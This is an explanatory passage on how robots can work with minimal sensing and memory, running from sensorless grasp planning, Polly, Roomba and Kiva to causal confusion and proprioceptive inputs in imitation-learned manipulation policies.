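Simultaneous contact is the least realistic assumption, and Goldberg acknowledged that it almost never holds perfectly. He therefore extended the method to an action called a push-grasp. The gripper moves sideways with one jaw leading until an edge of the part settles flat against that jaw. Then it closes. During the push, the part turns so that its centre of mass moves closer to the jaw. A second staircase, the push function, describes this turning, and the computer applies the two functions one after the other.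 The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Pushing also removes the 180° ambiguity for parts with no rotational symmetry. Their centre of mass is generally nearer to one side than the other, so a part rotated by 180° responds differently to the push. But the designer has to know where the centre of mass is and assume that friction with the table is uniform. The push must also be long enough, and no fixed distance is certain to be enough if the jaw pushes a corner straight towards the centre of mass. The plan can avoid such pushes after the first action.

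Goldberg tested push-grasp plans on robots at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California. An irregular four-sided part took four actions, and a house-shaped part took three. The plans worked as predicted in "almost all trials", which is too vague to calculate a failure rate from. Occasionally the part didn't finish turning during the push. Goldberg suspected that the push was too short or that the calculated centre of mass was slightly wrong. A robot without sensors doesn't detect such a failure, so it carries out the remaining squeezes and may pass on the part at the wrong angle.

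### What restriction contributed

Earlier planners let the gripper travel in any direction relative to its jaws, so each action was described by two numbers, the gripper's angle and its direction of travel. Goldberg allowed the gripper to close only at right angles to its jaws, which left only the angle to choose. The angle can still take infinitely many values, but they have only about n² different effects.

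Squeezes also preserve order. If three parts lie at increasing angles round the circle, a squeeze may bring some of them to the same angle, but it never swaps them. This makes a sequence of squeezes much easier to compute. In the general problem, each available action sends every state to some new state. The task is to find a sequence of actions that brings all states to one. By Goldberg's account, David Eppstein showed in 1990 that finding the shortest such sequence is NP-complete when actions may change the order. For actions that preserve it, Eppstein had a fast method, which would take time proportional to n⁴ for a gripper and a part with n sides. Goldberg used the part's geometry to reduce this to n² log n. Doubling the number of sides multiplies the time by a little over four with Goldberg's method and by sixteen with Eppstein's.

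Squeezing is an example of compliant motion, in which surfaces guide an object as it slides along them. Goldberg illustrates the idea with a robot somewhere in an empty square room. It can reach the north-west corner without knowing where it started, by driving north until a wall stops it and then west until another does. With obstacles and imprecise motion, a guaranteed plan may not exist. John Canny and John Reif proved in 1987 that deciding whether one exists is hard for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can handle every case. This question doesn't arise in Goldberg's problem, because a plan always exists.

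The narrower action space explains only part of that contrast. The section *Lower bounds for motion planning* in LaValle's textbook describes hardness of this kind for a robot among solid obstacles in three dimensions. Goldberg's part lies alone on a flat surface, and his gripper goes exactly where the program sends it, so the restricted environment explains much of the contrast. Eppstein's results allow a closer comparison because they concern the same kind of problem with and without the property that squeezes have.

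### RISC robotics

Goldberg argued that an algorithm that works for every part in a class can be a dependable component of a larger automated system. In 1994 he and Canny turned this idea into a research programme they called RISC robotics, for "reduced intricacy in sensing and control". The name alludes to reduced-instruction-set computer chips, which do complicated work through many simple instructions. Canny and Goldberg wanted to build industrial systems from simple devices, such as two-jaw grippers and light beams that a passing part interrupts, and use geometric algorithms for the difficult work.

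Chen and Ierardi considered a gripper whose only sensor measures the distance between its jaws once they have closed. For any finite set of known polygonal parts, they constructed a fixed sequence of squeezes that identifies which part is in the gripper. For example, squeezes at 0° and 45° line up both a 3 by 2 cm rectangle and a 3 by 2.5 cm one. After the second squeeze, the jaws are 2 cm apart if the gripper holds the first rectangle and 2.5 cm apart if it holds the other.

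Goldberg's later work kept the simple gripper but gave up the sparse sensing. In 2017, his group at the University of California, Berkeley, presented Dex-Net 2.0. It used a two-jaw gripper with a depth camera, and a neural network trained on millions of simulated examples chose where to grasp. The robot could pick up objects whose outlines nobody had entered beforehand, which a squeeze plan cannot do, but there was no longer a proof that its plan would work for every object in a stated class.

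### Designing a sensor from a plan

Most tasks need some sensing, and Michael Erdmann at Carnegie Mellon looked for a way to work out how much. In *Towards Task-Level Planning* (1992), he proposed starting with the plan. The designer first assumes the robot senses its state perfectly, though its motions may still be inaccurate, because planning is usually easy then. The resulting plan assigns an action to each state. The designer then looks for a sensor that reports only which action to take.

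Erdmann's example is a point that has to move into a disc, a simplified version of putting a peg into a hole. The robot needs only the direction between the peg and the hole, not the peg's full position, so a beacon at the hole that reports the direction of the peg is enough. If the beacon is wrong by a few degrees, the peg moves slightly off course, and later readings correct it. If the robot instead used a sensor that measures the peg's position on the table, and the sensor's error were larger than the hole, then near the hole the robot couldn't tell which side of it the peg was on.

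Even the exact direction is more than the robot needs. Suppose that its actual velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to a quarter of the commanded speed. If the peg is to the right of the hole, a command to move left brings it closer as long as

cos φ > 0.25, or φ < 75.5°

where φ is the angle between the peg's direction from the hole and due right. Erdmann calls this region a cone of progress. Four commands, left, right, up and down, have cones that cover the whole table and overlap generously. The sensor therefore only has to report which of four 90° sectors the peg is in, and the direction it relies on can be wrong by as much as 30°. With a perfect direction sensor the peg goes nearly straight to the hole, while with four sectors it takes a slower, more crooked path. The designer can therefore choose a simpler sensor and accept a slower robot.

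*Every Action-Based Sensor* (McFassel and Shell, 2020) showed that Erdmann's method can miss a suitable sensor. The method builds the plan backwards from the goal, which gives the fastest route from every state, but a slower route may need less information. In the paper's example, a robot in a small building with seven regions can sense only how bright its surroundings are and whether it can see a landmark. It can't tell regions C and D apart because both have medium light and a view of the landmark. The fastest plan requires different actions in C and D, so it won't work with these sensors. A longer, Z-shaped route uses the same action in both and gets the robot to the goal. A designer who considers only the fastest plan will therefore sometimes pay for a sensor that a slower plan wouldn't need.

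McFassel and Shell also found plans for which Erdmann's method gives no sensor. For example, a robot might pick one of two routes at random and keep to it, where one route passes through D before E and the other through E before D. Erdmann's method gives every state a number that must fall as the robot approaches the goal, so D's number would have to be both higher and lower than E's. The plan works only if the robot remembers which route it chose, and a sensor of this type has no memory. McFassel and Shell's algorithm finds such conflicts and removes actions in every combination that resolves them and leaves a working plan. Each resulting plan gives at least one sensor. They proved that the algorithm finds every sensor of Erdmann's type that a given plan allows, for tasks with a single goal and a finite number of states that the designer can tell apart to begin with.

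### The least a robot has to remember

Steven LaValle's group at the University of Oulu in Finland studies sensing and memory together. In *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022) call a system minimal sufficient if it can do its tasks but would fail at them if anyone took anything away. The group models the robot's memory as a state of its own, m, which changes with each observation o and determines the action a:

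m′ = φ(m, o),  a = π(m′)

The most complete memory would store every past observation and action, but it would grow without limit. A designer can shrink it by representing different histories with the same memory state. Two histories can share a state only if they would still share one after the same next action and observation. Otherwise the robot couldn't update its memory from what it had stored. The same action must also be suitable after either history.

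*A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a ring of rooms separated by gates. Each room has one red gate and one green gate. The robot has to keep going round in the same direction, so it should alternate between red and green gates. It can sense a gate's colour as it passes through, and it can choose to pass only through red gates or only through green ones. Three memory states are enough: no gate yet, last gate red, and last gate green. The robot doesn't need a map, a compass or the number of its room.

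An observer who sees only the sequence of colours and has to judge whether the robot has ever turned back needs a fourth state to record that it has. In another example, a robot starts at one end of an L-shaped corridor of unknown size, with a sensor that reports only when something blocks its way. It moves right until it is blocked and then up until it is blocked. It must count its steps if it has to work out the corridor's dimensions, but to reach the other end it only needs to remember whether it has turned the corner. In both examples, a robot can act correctly with less information than it would need to describe its situation.

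The group has proved that any given plan that works has a smallest memory and, under mild assumptions, that this memory is unique. Different plans can need different memories, so the proof doesn't identify one simplest robot for a task. In the 2023 paper, Sakcak and colleagues left open how a computer could find these smallest memories. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, gave exact conditions for when a memory or a sensor is sufficient, and applied them to finding the shortest way through a space with straight walls. These results help a designer recognise an adequate design, but they don't yet provide a general tool for producing one.

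The 2025 paper also distinguishes what a robot needs to carry out a plan from what it would need to compute one. For the two-squeeze plan, the gripper's controller only has to track which squeeze comes next, while the computer that made the plan needed the coordinates of every corner. If the factory switches to a new part, someone has to enter the new outline and rerun the program. Until then, the robot will keep squeezing at the old angles, and it has no sensor to detect the change.

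## Seeing only what one environment requires

Unlike Goldberg's gripper, a robot that drives among people and furniture needs sensors, but it may be able to ignore most of what they record. Ian Horswill, a student of Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built such a robot, Polly, in the early 1990s. Polly patrolled the corridors on the seventh floor of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and offered tours to visitors. Its black-and-white camera pointed at the floor and could see only people's legs, so visitors accepted a tour by waving a foot. Polly then led the way, playing a prepared speech at each landmark.

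Horswill's *Polly* puts the cost of an equivalent robot at about $10,000 and the length of the program at under a thousand lines. *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (Horswill, 1994) reports that the robot had given more than a hundred tours by the spring of 1993.

### Following the carpet

To avoid obstacles, Polly needed to find clear floor. The laboratory had a plain carpet, and most things standing on it had visible edges or markings. The program marked every pixel whose brightness differed noticeably from its neighbours. Then it moved up each column of the image from the bottom until it met a marked pixel. The number of pixels it passed was a rough measure of the clear floor in that direction. In the simplest version of the method, the robot turns towards the tallest strip of carpet in the image.

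Polly used a slightly more careful version. It took the shortest column on the left and the shortest on the right, and steered to keep the two equal. The shortest column in the middle third of the image set the speed:

v = α (d − d_stop)

Here d is the free distance ahead, d_stop is the distance at which the robot should stop, and α is a constant. When someone walked up to the robot, d fell below d_stop, so v became negative and the robot backed away.

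The images measured only 64 by 48 pixels, and the computer processed 15 of them a second. At one metre per second, Polly moved less than 7 cm between images, so each decision only had to be safe for that distance. Horswill compared Polly with other robots of the time, including FINALE, which ran on a computer of similar speed but processed one image about every 33 seconds and drove at 0.2 metres per second. The comparison is loose because the robots did different jobs.

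### From stereo vision to column tracing

Stereo vision was a more common way to find free floor. Two cameras photograph the scene from slightly different positions. The computer picks out distinctive features, usually edges, matches them between the two images, and uses the shift in each feature's position to calculate its distance. It then projects the features onto the floor plan and treats any floor with nothing projected onto it as free.

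Stereo matching takes a lot of computation. The plain carpet in Polly's laboratory posed a worse problem: it had no features to match, so stereo couldn't measure the part of the scene that mattered most. A stereo system can get round this by assuming that the floor is flat wherever it finds no features. It then works in offices because their floors are flat, although it never measures the carpet. Horswill concluded that "truly general systems are extremely rare" and that engineers easily miss such assumptions because they tend to choose test data that fit them.

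Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, derived column tracing from stereo by replacing one part at a time. Each replacement leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged under a stated condition:

1. Replace the distance in metres with any number that increases with distance. The condition is that the robot uses distances only for comparison.
2. Replace the distance calculation with height in the image. The condition is that all obstacles rest on a flat floor and the program has some way to tell floor pixels from obstacle pixels.
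3. Replace the floor detector with a texture detector. The condition is that the floor is plain and the obstacles are textured.

The first replacement works because an increasing function g preserves order, so x is greater than y exactly when g(x) is greater than g(y). A robot that only has to decide whether the left or the right side has more room therefore doesn't need distances in metres. It can also compare a distance with a threshold T, as long as the designer converts it to g(T).

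The reason for the second is simplest to see with a level camera. Let F be the camera's focal length, c its height above the floor, n the distance of a point along the floor, and z the point's height. In the image, the point appears below the horizon by

y = F (c − z) / n

For points on the floor, z is 0, so y shrinks as n grows, and farther points appear higher in the image. Polly's camera tilted downwards, which changes the formula but not this order. If the camera is 60 cm above the floor, a floor point 1 m away appears 0.6F below the horizon, and one 2 m away appears 0.3F below it. The edge of a low shelf, 30 cm above the floor and 1 m away, also appears 0.3F below the horizon. The program would therefore treat the shelf as being 2 m away, so obstacles must rest on the floor and not overhang it.

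A carpet with fine markings still meets the texture condition if the detector ignores detail at that scale and the obstacles have coarser markings. Carpet fibres look finer from farther away, so a detector that ignores them at the closest range also ignores them at every greater distance. Horswill's exact condition also requires a minimum viewing distance and even lighting.

### Where the robot works

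Horswill calls the set of environments in which a mechanism works its habitat. He calls two mechanisms conditionally equivalent if they behave alike in every environment that meets a stated condition. Each replacement above gives a conditionally equivalent mechanism, so in a building that meets all the conditions, column tracing works wherever stereo works. Let H_s be the habitat of the specialised mechanism, H_g that of the general one, and C₁ to Cₙ the sets of environments that meet each condition. Then

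H_s ⊇ H_g ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The right-hand side is the set of environments where the general mechanism works and every condition holds. The symbol ⊇ means that the specialised mechanism works in all of these environments, and perhaps in others. Using distances only for comparison is a condition on the robot's task, so Polly's formula has two conditions on the building, one about the flat floor and one about texture.

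The habitat may be larger than the formula guarantees for two reasons. First, a condition may be stricter than necessary. Horswill's proof assumes that obstacles have texture all over, but a plain white box on a grey carpet still has a visible lower edge, and the column trace stops there. Second, the general mechanism may fail where the specialised one works. Stereo might match a stripe on a box with the identical stripe next to it and get the distance wrong, but column tracing only has to find where the box meets the floor.

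### Predicted and observed failures

The derivation also helps a designer predict how the robot will fail in a new building. On a boldly patterned carpet, the column trace would stop at the first mark, every direction would look blocked, and the robot would stand still or back away. Horswill didn't report a test on such a carpet, but he saw the same kind of error on floors that broke the texture condition in other ways. The robot mistook the boundary between two carpets for an obstacle. He added a detector for boundaries that crossed the robot's path, but a boundary that ran alongside a wall could still confine the robot to the strip between them. On the shiny tiles of the ninth floor and the basement, the robot reacted to reflections of the ceiling lights. The reflections moved with the robot, and one close in front could make it back into a wall.

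To use Polly on patterned carpet, a designer needs to change only the texture detector, because height in the image is still a valid measure of distance. If the carpet has distinctive colours, a colour detector could find the floor instead. Horswill also suggested including both detectors and switching between them, if the robot has enough information to choose the right one.

A drop is more dangerous than a patterned carpet. If the floor ends in a drop and the surface below is equally plain, the column trace may continue across the edge and count the lower surface as free floor. The robot would stop if uneven light made the edge visible. Stereo would have no features to match on either surface, and it would make the same mistake if it assumed a flat floor where it had no matches. Horswill also tried Polly in Brown University's computer science department, which had a downward staircase.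 He thought the robot might detect the edge but was "not brave enough to test it".

If an obstacle is plain and exactly as bright as the carpet, the camera records no edge and the robot drives into it. Some objects in the MIT laboratory matched the carpet in brightness and differed only in colour, which Polly's camera couldn't record. At Brown, dim light and weak contrast between the walls and carpet sometimes caused the robot to drive into a wall it hadn't detected. The robot can also mistake a plain obstacle of a different brightness for floor if the obstacle's lower edge is below the bottom of the image, because the trace then starts on the obstacle itself.

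Most of Polly's errors were false alarms, and light caused many of them. In a run of some 30 laps over about an hour and a half, the robot made three errors, not counting motor and battery faults. Two occurred when bright sunlight from an office doorway looked like an obstacle. The third came after workers fitted dimmer ceiling lights. The robot veered away from a dark patch in the corridor, lost sight of the right-hand wall, and turned as if it had reached the lift lobby. Horswill could make the program accept darker floor, but then the robot no longer stopped for dark obstacles in dark places. Instead, he placed an obstacle opposite the dark patch to stop the robot from veering, and closing the office doors blocked the sunlight. Both remedies changed the building to suit the robot, a small departure from Brooks's rule against artificial environments.

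Horswill didn't give an overall failure rate, because he thought too many features of the surroundings affected it for a controlled experiment. His evidence is a list of one robot's failures, mostly in two buildings. The failures agree well with his derivation, but he wrote the derivation after the robot was built, so the agreement is weaker evidence than correct predictions made in advance would be.

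The formula also works only if someone has listed all the conditions. Polly's camera could record only a narrow range of brightness, so it could not handle sunlight and office light together. A designer who considered only the flat floor and the plain carpet would not have expected this problem. Listing the conditions is even harder for learned policies, which can rely on cues that nobody chose.

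### Finding the way without a route

Horswill used the same method to simplify route-finding. A geometric path planner computes a complete path to the goal from a detailed map. In a building of corridors, a robot has to choose a direction only at intersections, so it can plan on a simple graph of the corridors instead. Polly's corridors also formed a grid, so the robot did not need a plan. If the goal was farther north, Polly turned north at the next opportunity, and it did the same for the other directions.

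Between intersections, the robot still had to keep track of which way it was going. As Horswill put it, "Polly stores its state in its motor," meaning that the program didn't need to store the direction separately because the robot was already facing that way.

A missed landmark usually did little harm, because Polly had no plan that would need repair. It drove past its goal, recognised a landmark beyond it and turned back. Landmark recognition was the weakest part of the system. Because the corridors were narrow, Polly normally approached each landmark from the same angle, and the program could compare the view with a stored image or a short list of features. For the kitchen, it used an image of 16 by 12 pixels. Polly recognised the kitchen in all ten trials going east and in eight out of ten going west, but westward recognition failed completely after someone moved the water bottles in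 the kitchen doorway. People standing in the way also hid landmarks, often just after a visitor had accepted a tour.

### Cleaning without knowing where

The first Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot launched in September 2002, used no landmarks and didn't track its position, so it couldn't clean in neat parallel rows as a person might. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, its co-inventor Jones (2020) recalls that people advised his team to program the robot to remember where it had been. Software alone couldn't do this, because the robot also needed sensors to measure its position, and around 2000 these would have added more than $1,000 to its cost.

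Jones describes a minimal program with two behaviours. Cruise always drives the robot forward. Escape takes over when the front bumper hits something. The robot turns right if the left switch closes and left if the right switch closes. If both close, the program picks a direction arbitrarily. Once the way is clear, Cruise takes over again. The two switches give four possible observations and the robot has three actions, so there are 3^4 = 81 fixed reactive policies. The real product needed more behaviours. This version cannot detect the top of a staircase, for example.

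The robot's shape made such a simple escape possible. Roomba is round, with its drive wheels on the diameter, so it can always turn on the spot to get away from an obstacle. The designer of a square robot would have to allow for corners that swing out and catch on a chair leg.

The cost of this simplicity is that the robot cleans some places again and again before it reaches others. Jones gives no figures for coverage, but a rough model shows the scale of the loss. Suppose that the robot's cleaning strokes fall at random and that their total area is k times the area of the floor. The fraction of the floor still dirty is then about

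e^(−k)

With k = 1, a systematic robot could clean the whole floor, but a random one would miss about 37% of it. The random robot needs k = 3 to leave 5% uncleaned and k = 4.6 to leave 1%. It probably does worse in real rooms, since it seldom wanders into the space behind a sofa. It also can't detect when it has finished.

The waste is acceptable because the robot works unattended. Jones's team made a similar compromise to save power. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have drained Roomba's battery in about a minute, so the team used a carpet sweeper, a rotating brush that cleans more slowly and less deeply. They reasoned that daily cleaning would keep surface dirt from working its way into the carpet. They later added a three-watt vacuum because people in a focus group had halved the price they would pay when they learned that the robot didn't have one.

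Roomba's random path also has an advantage over Polly's landmarks, because a moved chair changes where Roomba bumps and turns but doesn't make a stored image or map out of date. Jones wrote that better ways to measure position were available by 2020, so the case for leaving out position sensing depended partly on prices when Roomba was designed.

### Changing the place to fit the robot

Warehouse operators can give a robot its position cheaply by putting markers on the floor. Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, built squat robots that drive under shelving units, lift them and carry them to workers at the edge of the storage area. Robohub describes two-dimensional codes every 40 inches (about one metre) on the floor, which the robots read as they pass. According to Xconomy's *Kiva’s Robots Hit Their Stride…er, Slide*, the robots report their positions to a master system and detect nearby objects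 with infrared sensors.

Between codes, a robot only has to estimate its movement over about a metre. If its wheel measurements are off by 1%, it is about a centimetre out of position when it reaches the next code and can correct itself. Without codes, a 1% error would add up to a metre over a 100-metre trip.

In *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (2008), Kiva's engineers Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz contrast their system with planetary exploration and search and rescue, where a robot may know little about its surroundings. They write that a "controlled, known environment" greatly simplified the design and made it practical. Polly had relied on an existing grid of corridors, but Kiva's engineers laid out their own grid, with storage in the middle and work stations around the edge. The robots could then plan their routes with a standard version of A*,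 a search method that tries the most promising routes first.

People normally stayed at the stations, but during one installation an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto the robots' floor to reach the rafters. The staff marked off a large keep-out zone in the software, and the robots drove around it and kept supplying the workers. The robots didn't need to recognise an electrician because the staff closed off the area for them, which required somebody to announce the visit.

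Coordinating the robots was still difficult on the controlled floor. The central software had to decide which robot should bring which shelf to which worker, with tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of storage bins to consider, and workers took varying amounts of time to respond. Wurman and colleagues judged it impractical to compute one best plan for the whole warehouse, so the software made each decision as it came up, using rules that estimated the resources each option would use. Because the restriction made it easy for each robot to find its way, the engineers could concentrate on coordinating hundreds of them.

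The first permanent installation opened in the summer of 2006 at a Staples warehouse in Pennsylvania, with 30 robots and five stations. It grew to more than 150 robots, and workers on the Kiva side filled orders at more than twice the rate of those using the old conveyors. These are the company's figures, and they measure the effect of the whole change, including the walking that workers no longer had to do, so they don't isolate the effect of the floor codes or the separation from people.

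Amazon later bought Kiva and, in an older count, reported more than 750,000 mobile robots in its fleet. It was much slower to let such robots work outside barriers. In June 2022 the company announced Proteus, which moves wheeled carts and navigates around people. Mui (2022) reported in *Fortune* that Proteus, unlike earlier models, would not be confined to caged-off areas. Amazon acknowledged that putting robots safely in the same space as people had historically been difficult.

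Four years later, Proteus was working at 25 sites in the United States, and only in dock areas, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push* (2026). It shares space with people, but only in that part of the building. In factories too, most new transport robots carry their own sensing and decision-making on board, according to *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics*, unlike the Volvo robots, which depend on ceiling cameras. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a new version of Proteus that takes instructions in ordinary language. Amazon was then testing it in its laboratories and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

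## Withholding inputs from learned robot policies

Horswill chose every cue that Polly used, so he could work out where each one would fail. Many newer robots learn by imitation instead. A person carries out a task many times, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records what the sensors reported and what the person did. The computer then adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible. This method, behavioural cloning, looks for the policy π that minimises

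Σ L(π(oₜ), aₜ)

where oₜ is the observation at moment t, aₜ is the person's action, and L measures how far the policy's action is from it. The sum gives equal credit to an input that made the person act and one that merely changed at the same time. An extra sensor can therefore make the robot worse.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recorded driver well, but the one that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on an input that predicted the demonstrator's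 action but did not cause it.

To see how training can miss the fault, suppose the recording lasts an hour, with ten images a second, and the driver brakes 100 times for three seconds each.

1. When the driver brakes, the light appears in the next image. It is therefore on in 29 of the 30 images in which the driver is braking, and in one image after the driver lets go.
2. The rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the driver in only two images each time, the first with the brake on and the first with it off again.
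3. That makes 200 errors in 36,000 images, or 0.6%. A network that looks for pedestrians could easily make more.
4. A test on new recordings gives the same low error, because a person was driving in those too.
5. On the road, the network controls the brake. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, and the light stays off. The car never brakes.

The 200 errors include every image in which the driver started to brake, but they have no more weight in the sum than any other 200 errors.

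De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in computer games by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. Networks that saw the number needed many more demonstrations to play as well as networks that didn't, or never played as well. In Pong, networks that saw the number matched the player's actions in unseen recordings more closely but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cited driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

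One remedy was to train a single network with randomly chosen inputs switched off, then try different combinations of inputs on the task itself. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, but the method scores each input separately, so it needed only tens of trial runs on two simple control tasks. It works much less well when each input mixes several things together, as camera pixels do.

### A policy that memorised the height of a table

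A robot arm measures its own joint angles, from which a computer can calculate the gripper's exact position. Roboticists call such measurements proprioceptive state and usually feed them to a policy along with the camera images. If the table is always at the same height during training, the gripper always closes at the same height too, so the policy can learn to close the gripper at that height without locating the object.

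Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested policies without proprioceptive input in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (September 2025). Most of their experiments used π0, a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into arm movements. They collected 300 demonstrations, about five hours' worth, for each of three tasks: putting a pen in a holder, lifting a bottle off a step and putting a lid on a teacup. They kept the table at 80 cm and the objects within a small area, so that any ability to cope with other positions had to come from the policy rather than from varied data.

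They then ran 30 trials in each condition and counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. The results for the pen were:

| What the policy received | Table at 80 cm, as in training | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm position, ordinary wrist camera | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| The same, with the reported height corrected by hand for the new table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
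| The same, trained with random errors of up to 5 cm in the reported height | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| No arm position, ordinary wrist camera | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| No arm position, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The hand-corrected row is the clearest evidence about the cause, because the cameras and the table were the same as in the row above it and only the reported height differed. Tests at 80 cm would not have shown a difference between the versions, since all of them scored 30 out of 30 at that height.

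Without the arm's position as an input, the policy succeeded in every trial at 72 cm but in only a little more than half at 90 cm. An ordinary wrist camera sometimes loses sight of the target, and a policy without the arm's position then has no other precise input to rely on. Wide-angle cameras, one above the gripper and one below, kept the target in view, but π0 still failed every trial at the other heights when it also received the arm's position. Removing the arm's position worked fully on the pen task only when the researchers also widened the camera view.

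The policy's success also depended on how its actions were expressed. Zhao and colleagues had the policy choose how far to move the gripper from its current position. When it chose absolute positions or changes in joint angles instead, it still succeeded at 80 cm but failed every trial when the table or pen holder was moved. The same change in joint angles moves the gripper differently depending on how the arm is bent, so the same view of the pen no longer leads to the right movement.

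Across the three tasks, removing the arm's position and widening the view raised average success at new heights from 0% to 85%. Removing the position also helped on two harder tasks with ordinary cameras. Success at folding a shirt after the robot's arms had been moved sideways rose from 18% to 83%, and success at fetching a bottle from a refrigerator that had been moved rose from 12% to 78%. Two other kinds of policy, trained on the pen demonstrations, showed a similar pattern.

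These experiments made the arm's position as misleading as possible, because the table stayed still in training but moved in every test. A factory that bolts its table at 80 cm can keep the arm's position as an input.

### What the wider view supplied

Zhao and colleagues also varied the cameras for policies without the arm's position. With only an overhead camera, the robot succeeded in 22% of trials at new table heights and 13% with the pen holder moved sideways. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised these rates to 98% and 58%, and then removing the overhead camera raised both to 100%. The overhead view changes when the table moves, but a wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its view of the pen can stay much as it was in training. With the table at 100 cm, the robot failed every trial with the overhead camera and succeeded in every trial without it.

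Wide-angle cameras can also restore some of the information the designer withheld. In *Rethinking Camera Choice*, Xue, Min and colleagues (2026) trained policies without the arm's position, then tested how accurately the policies' image-processing networks could be used to estimate it. In a cup-lifting task, the error was 12.3 cm with an ordinary camera and a plain background, but 2.4 cm with a wide-angle camera and a detailed background. The background provides landmarks, which may be why Zhao and colleagues' policies could need more training after someone moved the robot and table to a new place.

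The wider view still helped in Xue and colleagues' tests. Across six simulated tasks with detailed backgrounds, policies using a single wrist camera averaged 66% success with a wide-angle camera and 34% with an ordinary one. But policies trained with one wide-angle lens often failed with another, because they had learned to expect objects to appear at a certain size in the image. Randomly enlarging and shrinking the training images reduced this problem.

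### Keeping the arm's position

Several studies from 2026 found ways to make the arm's position useful. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) first looked for the moments when this input did harm. They ran a camera-only policy on a simulated assembly task, but for ten steps at a time they used the actions of a policy that also received the arm's position. The switch made little difference while the arm continued a movement, but did much more damage when the arm had to locate something and start a new movement.

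Their explanation is that the arm's position reduces the training error quickly, so the part of the network that processes images learns less. They estimated the probability ρ that the robot was changing from one movement to another, and multiplied each update to the arm-position part of the network by a factor proportional to 1 − ρ. That part therefore learned less when a change was likely. Over six tasks on real robots, the camera-only policy succeeded in 76 of 120 trials, the policy given arm position without this adjustment in 52, and the policy with the adjustment in 99. The adjusted policy also did best when the researchers put objects in places not in the training data.

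*GeoProp* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's position to calculate where the gripper appears in the image, then gives the policy the visual features from that spot. This ties the position measurement to what is in front of the gripper, but engineers must know exactly where the camera is relative to the robot.

Changing an input's reference point can be enough to make a policy more reliable. In *When Absolute State Fails*, Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) trained a rail-mounted robot to pick up fallen bottles from shop shelves and stand them upright. With absolute positions, it succeeded in 2.5% of trials, and its movements on unfamiliar shelves were so dangerous that the researchers stopped the test. When they measured the rail positions relative to the start of each attempt, it succeeded in 37.5% of trials, compared with 20% when the policy received no state. The researchers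 also changed how the policy expressed its actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input.

Past positions can also help. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of supplying the robot's current position on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. All five did slightly better than the 54.6% success rate without it, but only the best, at 57.7%, clearly exceeded chance variation. On 20 longer tasks, supplying the last eight positions raised success from 28.4% to 39.0%. Supplying the current position eight times gave only 30.8%, so the benefit came mostly from the record of movement. That record probably helps the policy distinguish stages of a task that look alike in a single image (a case of partial observability). Much longer histories hurt performance, especially when the robot had to turn knobs and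 press switches.

| Test | No position input | Plain position input | Reworked position input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, six tasks on real robots | 63% | 43% | 83% |
| *GeoProp*, 63 simulated tasks, Diffusion Policy | 68.1% | 66.8% | 75.3% |
| *GeoProp*, seven simulated tasks, π0 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Alvarez and colleagues, bottles on shelves | 20% | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 20 longer simulated tasks | 28.4% | 28.2% | 39.0% |

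The reworked input did better than no input in all five comparisons, which is good evidence against a general rule of removing the arm's position. The evidence is weaker for a robot that must work at heights not covered in its training. Alvarez and colleagues ran the test most similar to the one with the moved table. On unfamiliar shelves, the reworked input scored 25% and no input scored 20%, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few trials.

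A robot can balance using little more than measurements of its own body. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid that walks and recovers from pushes using only its joint measurements and its previous commands. Without the previous commands, it was much worse at following a desired speed. The difference between a commanded and a measured joint position carries information about the forces on the body. In de Haan and colleagues' games, the previous action was the input that made the policy worse, so a designer can't judge an input by its type alone.

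### Noise and varied data

Engineers can make a misleading input less reliable in training instead of removing it. Random errors in the reported height helped Zhao and colleagues' pen policy, but much more with the table at 72 cm than at 90 cm. The errors reached only 5 cm either way, which may be why they helped less when the table was raised 10 cm. Lu and colleagues hid the arm's position at random during training. Their policy then succeeded in 70 of 120 real trials, better than with the plain input but slightly worse than with the camera alone.

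Noise in the wrong input can strengthen a shortcut. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, added random errors to the reported position of an object in simulation and left the arm's position exact. Because demonstrators steer towards the object, the arm's position also indicates where the object is. The policy learns to combine the two, and gives the object reading a weight of about

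α = V / (V + s²)

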